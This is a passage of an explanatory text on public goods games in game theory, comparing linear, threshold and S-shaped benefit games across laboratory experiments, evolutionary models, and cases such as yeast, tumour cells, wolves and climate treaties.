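The failures at 10% are easy to explain, because a player who cares only about money does better to give nothing and take the risk. At 50%, a group that shares the cost equally earns no more than one that gives nothing. At 90%, success would have made everyone much better off, yet half of the groups failed.

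Abou Chakra and Traulsen point out that most groups missed the target only narrowly, which is worse than giving nothing. If six players give €18 each, they collect €108 and have €22 each left, but with a 90% risk of losing that money, each can expect to keep only €2.20. If they had given nothing, each could have expected to keep €4.

This is hard to avoid because so many outcomes are equilibria. When the risk is high, three players could give €4 every round while the others give nothing, or all six could give €2. All six could also give nothing until round six and then give €4 each in every round. Players who give little at first may be free riding or may intend to make up the difference later, and the others can't tell which until few rounds are left.

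*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups, even culturally mixed ones, did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Determined free riders didn't respond, but cooperative players coped better with a shortfall and were less likely to give up as failure approached.

### Comparing linear and threshold games directly

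Separate experiments differ in their subjects, stakes and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a threshold. Kas and colleagues knew of no earlier direct comparison between linear and step-level games, so they ran both in the same laboratory. In their first experiment, 120 people in Vancouver played 20 to 40 rounds in groups of three, with new groups after every ten rounds. Players acted as owners of lakeside businesses and chose how many pollution tokens to treat and how many to dump. Players with equal endowments had 30 tokens each. Subjects earned $11.45 on average.

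Treating a waste token cost its owner 1 unit. In the linear game, each dumped token cost the group 2 units, shared equally, so treating waste is the same as contributing to a linear public good with r = 2. In the step-level game, each member lost 60 units if the group dumped more than half of its tokens. Otherwise, dumping had no shared cost.

With equal endowments, people treated about 12% of their tokens in the linear game and 35% in the step-level game. The threshold seems to have mattered for the expected reason, since players in the step-level game were more likely to treat over half of their tokens if doing so would have saved the group in the previous round. Kas and colleagues found no such effect in the linear game.

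But the step-level game also offered a larger reward for cooperating. In both games, each player lost 60 units if everyone dumped everything. In the best outcome with equal shares, each player lost 30 units in the linear game and only 15 in the step-level game. Some of the extra cooperation may reflect this larger reward. Even with the same threshold, groups with equal endowments in a second experiment of 129 people avoided the loss a little less than half the time.

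Different people played the two games in that study. Mullett and colleagues had the same people play under different benefit curves, but the curves were smooth and had no threshold. Subjects filled in a table like Fischbacher's for groups of four with 20 points each. In one game the benefit rose in a straight line, in another each contribution added less than the one before, and in a third each added more.

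Of the 114 subjects, 100 changed their behaviour with the curve. In line with the incentives, people gave more under growing returns than under shrinking ones when others gave a lot, and less when others gave little.

Using all three curves also separated people who behave identically in the linear game. Someone who gives nothing in that game may be maximizing their earnings or refusing to take part. Under growing returns, a maximizer gives everything if the others do, while someone who refuses to take part still gives nothing. Mullett and colleagues classified 11% of people as maximizers, 20% as non-contributors and 69% as conditional cooperators. An experiment that gave the same people a linear game and a true threshold game, with equal gains from full success, would compare behavior even more cleanly.

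### What experiments can say about evolution

In a laboratory session, the same people change their behaviour over an hour or so. In an evolutionary model, strategies spread because people copy them or because those who use them have more offspring. Both processes can lead to the same stable point, so when a result matches a prediction, we can't tell from the match which process produced it.

Bolle and Spiller's players, for example, saw their own payoff and the number of contributors, but not who had contributed. They could learn from their own experience, but they couldn't identify a successful player to copy. Copying can produce different behavior from learning by experience. Defectors earn more than contributors in the same group, so people who copy the most successful member of their own group will stop contributing even when their contribution is pivotal. To test the imitation in a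 well-mixed model, experimenters would have to show players what people in other groups did and earned. When people do see such information, they copy successful players to some extent, but this effect can be small compared with their general willingness to cooperate.

People also care about more than money. Bolle and Spiller's model fits later behaviour best if it assumes that people treat the cost of contributing as about a quarter lower than it is, perhaps because they enjoy helping. At a threshold of one, this assumption raises the predicted share of contributors from 26% to 33%, close to the observed 36%. A modeller can include such preferences in the gains from switching. But if the modeller estimates them from the same choices the model is meant to predict, a good fit is weaker evidence for the model.

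Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated the evolution of strategies in the climate game. At a risk of 90%, the simulated groups reached the target more than 80% of the time, compared with half of the student groups. The most common strategy was to give nothing in the first five rounds and the maximum in the last five. The simulation shows where many generations of selection against strategies that miss the target might lead, while the experiment shows how a group of strangers may coordinate in a single game, the first time they face the problem.

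Moderate uncertainty about the target also lowered the simulated groups' success rate from 95% to 80%, and greater uncertainty lowered it to 50%. Players gave earlier when contributions earned interest. Experimenters could test both predictions by letting people play the climate game several times with new partners.

Evolutionary models are often used to study whether a few cooperators can spread among defectors. This starting point is harder to reproduce in the laboratory, because people arrive already willing to cooperate. If 40% to 60% of them contribute in the first round, a threshold game with a critical mass of 24% starts well above that level. Such an experiment can show whether cooperation lasts, but not how it began. To study how it begins, an experimenter could place a few people among computer players that nearly always defect, and let the computers copy whichever strategy earns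 more.

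## Matching a game to a real case

Experimenters set the payoffs in their own experiments, but anyone matching a game to a yeast culture, a wolf pack or a treaty negotiation has to work out the payoffs first. Broom and colleagues sort nine named games by how much the contributors produce, how the group divides it and who bears the cost. Predicting what will happen also requires knowing a contributor's own share and how groups form.

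### Five questions

Finding out how the benefit changes with one more contributor requires data at several numbers of contributors, because a straight line, a step and an S-shaped curve can all give the same benefit when nobody contributes and the same benefit when everybody does.

The choice of game depends partly on whether the cost of helping is fixed or shared. The cost is shared if a second helper reduces the first one's work, as when drivers shovel snow together. It is fixed if a second helper makes no difference to that work, as when cells each make their own enzyme.

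Whether contributing persists as a group grows can depend on whether members divide the benefit. Suppose a hunt needs three hunters, hunting costs each of them 0.2, and the catch is worth 1 to each member of a group of five. In a group of ten, the same catch is worth only 0.5 to each member, so the cost-to-benefit ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Hunting then dies out, because the highest sustainable ratio when three of ten members must hunt is 0.31. If every member enjoyed the benefit in full, as with a warning call, the ratio would stay at 0.2 and contributing could persist.

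Matching a game to a real case requires knowing whether a contributor shares in its own product. *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons* (Archetti, Scheuring and Yu, 2020) treats any extra benefit to the producer as a reduction in the producer's cost. This works if the extra benefit is the same whatever the others do, but it isn't the same when the benefit levels off as contributions increase.

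Matching a game to a real case also depends on how groups form and how large they are compared with the population. *Mixed strategy under generalized public goods games* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2015) shows that, for any benefit curve, contributing in a population of Z with groups of n must raise a player's own benefit by more than c(Z−1)/(Z−n) on average, instead of by more than the cost c. With groups of five and a cost of 0.2, the required increase is 0.24 in a population of 25 and 0.36 in a population of ten. If groups form on a network, the result also depends on who copies whom, as explained earlier.

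### Yeast: a small private share can be enough

Yeast cells that live on sucrose secrete invertase, an enzyme that splits it into glucose and fructose. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a producer captures only about 1% of these sugars, and the rest diffuses away to other cells. In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) let producers compete with a strain that doesn't make the enzyme. The two strains usually ended up coexisting, which the experimenters attributed to a nonlinear benefit. They could change the outcome by varying the cost of cooperation or the amount of glucose in the medium.

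A simplified calculation shows why 1% can be enough. Suppose a cell's growth is the square root of the sugar it gets, measured so that each cell gets 1 unit when all cells produce, and that making the enzyme lowers growth by 0.05. A lone producer keeps 0.01 units of sugar, which adds 0.1 to its growth, more than the 0.05 it loses by making the enzyme. If everyone produces, the same 1% adds only 0.005. Producers therefore spread when rare and decline when common, settling at about 0.6% of the population. If growth were proportional to sugar, the 1% a producer keeps would always add 0.01, less than the 0.05 it loses, and producers would die out.

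In this calculation, producers settle at 24% if they keep 5% of the sugar. They take over completely if they keep more than about 10%, and die out if they keep less than 0.25%. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* describes the same three outcomes for yeast, depending on the resources needed to make the enzyme and the share of sugar the producers keep.

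Gore and colleagues call this a snowdrift game. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, object that yeast cells share with many neighbours, not one partner. The cost rule differs too, because each yeast producer bears the cost of its own enzyme. When helpers share the cost, as in a snowdrift game, the group does best if everyone cooperates, but MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a mixture of yeast strains can do best. A fixed cost per producer can lead to that result if growth stops rising before every cell is a producer.

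The laboratory mixtures may not occur in nature. In *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, Bozdag and Greig (2014) found that all 110 wild strains they examined produced invertase.

### Tumour cells: an S-shaped benefit and a critical mass

In *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics*, Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori measured more of the payoffs. They grew mouse pancreatic tumour cells that produce the growth factor IGF-II together with cells that lack the gene for it. The growth of non-producers was an S-shaped function of the amount of IGF-II. When IGF-II was plentiful, non-producers outgrew producers, which shows that producing it slows a cell's growth.

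The experimenters then varied the amount of blood serum in the medium. Serum contains growth factors, so the more there is, the less a cell gains from producing its own. Producers declined quickly at the usual 10% serum and increased when there was little serum. At intermediate levels the two types coexisted, though producers sometimes went extinct if they started out rare. Mixed cultures also grew fastest at an intermediate share of producers. An S-shaped benefit with a fixed cost predicts all of these results, including the critical mass.

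Group size is the weak point because it depends on how far the growth factor diffuses, which Archetti, Scheuring and Yu acknowledge is hard to measure. They therefore calculate predictions for several group sizes. A model fits data more easily when its group size can be adjusted than when it is fixed by measurement.

The game also suggests why drugs that remove growth factors might work only for a while. Tumour growth falls at first, but the same benefit now requires more producers, and the population may shift to a mixture with more of them.

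### Wolves: a measured benefit and an unknown cost

In cooperative hunting, observers can count the hunters and record how often they succeed, but they can't easily express the effort and risk in the same units as the food. Archetti, Scheuring and Yu fitted a curve to data on wolves hunting elk and calculated the outcomes for different costs of hunting, expressed as a fraction of the value of guaranteed success. If the cost is above about 0.2, hunting together dies out. Between about 0.08 and 0.2, there is a critical mass and a stable mixture of hunters and free riders. Below that range, the critical mass disappears.

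The success curve therefore narrows down the possible games, but choosing one also requires an estimate of the cost. That cost may not be fixed, if each wolf runs less risk of injury when more take part. Because wolf packs are mostly families, a model with random groups probably underestimates cooperation.

### Treaties and crowdfunding: thresholds that people choose

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 countries to ratify it, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of all industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. If a treaty never takes effect, the countries that ratified it have few obligations, so ratifying resembles contributing to a threshold game with a full refund. But once a climate treaty is in force, each further member that cuts emissions adds to the benefit.

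Suppose there are five countries, c = 1, r = 3 and the treaty needs three members. A country's gains from ratifying when 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 others ratify are then 0, 0, 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. Three countries ratify and earn 0.8 each, while the two outsiders earn 1.8 each. If the treaty needs all five, the gains are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, and everyone can earn 2. Negotiators can therefore improve the outcome by raising the threshold to five, but any single country can then block the treaty.

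Two features of treaties don't fit the standard models. First, all the countries belong to one group, so there is no larger population in which successful strategies can spread. A modeller should therefore look for equilibria instead of using the replicator equation. Second, some countries' participation matters more than others'. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Russia's share of emissions was large enough that the treaty could not take effect without Russia. A model that only counts members can't represent this.

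Hauert and McAvoy mention crowdfunding as an example of a threshold return. On all-or-nothing platforms, backers pay only if the campaign reaches its target, so the full-refund version applies. If the organiser keeps the money either way, the version without a refund applies. Backers can usually choose how much to give and can see the running total, so late backers know whether they are pivotal. But many campaigns sell a product that only backers receive. If the product is worth more to them than the pledge, they gain by backing even after the campaign has met its target, so there is no free-rider problem to model.

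### Do linear public goods exist?

Archetti and Scheuring found no reports of linear public goods outside experiments, and they point out that the effects of enzymes usually level off or follow an S-shaped curve. For example, Archetti, Scheuring and Yu report that in a colony of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, fewer than 15% of the cells are enough to clear the surroundings of toxic acetate. They say that linearity is never true in biology, but they also list whether any biological good is linear as an open question.

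Archetti, Scheuring and Yu argue more broadly that biologists have looked for explanations they don't need because they assumed the linear game. If the benefit is nonlinear, cooperators and defectors can coexist in random groups without kinship, repeated meetings or punishment. This is correct only if the cost of cooperating is low enough. They accept that kinship is required to explain sterile worker insects, which give up reproduction altogether. If cooperators need a critical mass to spread, a stable mixture also doesn't explain how cooperation began.

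The linear game describes few natural cases, but it is still useful, partly because it can serve as a worst case. *Human cooperation* calls the prisoner's dilemma the most challenging of the cooperative dilemmas, and the benefit curve shows when this is true. If full cooperation brings each of the n members a benefit B, the contributions add B/n each on average. When B/n is less than the cost of contributing, no one gains by contributing in the linear game, while on any other curve with the same endpoint some contributions add more than B/n and may cover their cost. When B/n is more than the cost, the linear game is the best case, since everyone contributes, whereas a threshold can leave the population stuck with no contributors. A remedy that works in the linear game may also fail in other games. For example, clustering can raise the critical mass in a threshold game when costs are high,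 as seen in the results on networks.

The linear game can also approximate a small part of a curved benefit function. In *Evolutionary stability in continuous nonlinear public goods games* (Molina and Earn, 2016), players can contribute any amount, and a player gains by giving slightly more wherever the slope of the benefit function exceeds 1. This slope corresponds to r/n in the linear game. In the earlier example of five investors with the benefit function 2√t, a small increase in investment returns 1.41 per unit if the total is 0.5, and 0.63 if it is 2.5. Linear games with those returns correctly predict that investment will rise in the first case and fall in the second, but not that it will settle at a total of 1.

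The linear game is a useful baseline because its effects are additive. When r is below n, large random groups don't cooperate at all, so if cooperation appears after a modeller adds a network or a reputation system, the addition must have caused it. Zhang and colleagues use the linear curve as a benchmark in this way. In a threshold game, the modeller would first have to subtract the cooperation that the threshold sustains.

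### When a step can replace an S-shaped curve

Archetti and Scheuring describe S-shaped benefits with the function

b(i) = b[a(i) − a(0)]/[a(n) − a(0)], where a(i) = 1/(1 + e^(s(m−i))).

Here i is the number of contributors, m is the position of the steepest point and s is the steepness. A very large s gives a step, and a very small s gives a straight line. Archetti and Scheuring conclude that steepness hardly affects the stable mixture unless the curve is nearly straight, so a threshold game can approximate most other games.

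The next table tests this for groups of five with b = 1. The steepest point lies halfway between two and three contributors, and s is 4, 2 and 1 in the three middle rows. Each pair of numbers gives the critical mass, then the stable share.

| Benefit added by contributors 1 to 5 | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.2 | Cost 0.3 | Highest sustainable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 (step) | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.24, 0.76 | 0.34, 0.66 | 0.375 |
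| 0.00, 0.12, 0.76, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.87 | 0.23, 0.77 | 0.36, 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.04, 0.22, 0.47, 0.22, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.22, 0.78 | nobody contributes | 0.29 |
| 0.13, 0.23, 0.29, 0.23, 0.13 | everyone contributes | 0.21, 0.79 | nobody contributes | 0.24 |
| 0.2 each (linear) | everyone contributes | no effect | nobody contributes | 0.2 |

At a cost of 0.2, the step is a good approximation even for a gentle curve. At 0.3, it predicts cooperation where there is none, and at 0.1 it can predict a critical mass that doesn't exist. The step is therefore a safe approximation only if the cost is well above what the first and last contributions add and well below the highest cost at which cooperation can be sustained.

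Players must also have a fixed amount to contribute. When the amount can evolve, Deng and Chu find that an S-shaped benefit can support a robust ESS in which players give more than half of their endowment, unlike the fragile ESS in the threshold game.

Károlyi and Scheuring's *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment* uses a threshold game to study population density. The habitat has a fixed number of sites, some of them empty, and a group consists of whoever occupies n randomly chosen sites. An empty site contributes nothing, so it has the same effect as a defector. With five sites per group, a threshold of three and a cost of 0.2, cooperators tend towards 76% of all sites. They then make up 84% of living individuals if 90% of sites are occupied, and all of them if 76% are occupied. Below 24% occupancy, cooperators can't reach the critical mass, and cooperation collapses.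 Károlyi and Scheuring suggest that a rising share of cooperators could therefore be a warning sign of collapse, which experimenters could test in microbes.

The table shows how far this prediction depends on the step. At a cost of 0.2, the collapse would come at 21% to 24% occupancy for all the curves except the straight line. At a cost of 0.1, it would come at 15% with a step, at 8% with the middle curve and never with the gentlest one. To predict a collapse, an ecologist therefore needs to know what the first few contributors achieve on their own.

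### Common mistakes

- Using one name for different payoffs. Earlier sections described two different "snowdrift games", and Archetti and Scheuring call every threshold game a volunteer's dilemma. The sign is that papers on "the same" game disagree about basic results. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, for example, find that continuous contributions often remove the coexistence known from the classical game. Writing out C_k and D_k settles the matter.
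- Confusing r with r/n. Archetti, Scheuring and Yu call r the per capita return and say that it has to exceed the group size for cooperation to pay. As with Hauert and McAvoy's use of the term, a per capita return above 1 in a linear dilemma gives the mistake away.
- Keeping a cost fixed that helpers should share. The sign is that the total cost in the model rises with every helper although the job stays the same size. As the volunteer's dilemma showed, this mistake also lowers the optimal level of helping.
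- Holding the threshold constant while the group grows. The sign is that the required share of contributors shrinks towards zero. With ρ = 0.2, a threshold of three in a group of 100 allows a stable mixture with about 3% contributors. If the threshold instead stays at 60% of the group, contributing dies out.
- Drawing conclusions about all dilemmas from the linear game. The sign is a claim that cooperation "requires" kinship or repetition, supported only by a model with linear benefits. Archetti and Scheuring give the example of *Salmonella* cells that die while releasing a toxin that helps the others. A 2008 study attributed their persistence to the way the bacteria form groups, although its own data showed a benefit that levels off, which might have been enough.

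### From the answers to a game

The answers about the benefit curve and the cost determine which game to use, and the other three answers modify it. If the group divides a fixed benefit, b falls as n grows. If contributors get nothing from their own product, contributing never raises a player's own payoff in the linear game. If the population is small, a fixed cost is multiplied by (Z−1)/(Z−n). The table is for large populations with random groups, and thresholds θ are between 1 and n unless otherwise noted.

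| What one more contributor adds | Cost | Game | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same each time | Fixed | Linear | Nobody contributes if r < n, everyone if r > n |
| Everything, if first | Shared | Snowdrift | One stable mixture if c < b |
| Everything, if first | Fixed | Volunteer's dilemma | One stable mixture if c < b, with fewer volunteers |
| Everything, if number θ | Fixed, no refund | Threshold | Nobody, or a mixture above a critical mass if costs are low |
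| Everything, if number θ | Fixed, refunded after failure | Threshold with refund | One stable mixture if c < b, but a slow start |
| Everything, if number θ | Shared | Snowdrift with threshold | Nobody, or a mixture above a critical mass if costs are low |
| Everything, if last of all n | Fixed, no refund | All-or-nothing threshold | Nobody or everyone if c < b |
| Less each time | Fixed | Discounting | One stable mixture at intermediate costs |
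| More each time | Fixed | Synergy | Nobody or everyone at intermediate costs |
| First more, then less | Fixed | S-shaped benefit | Like the threshold game if the cost exceeds what the first and last contributions add |
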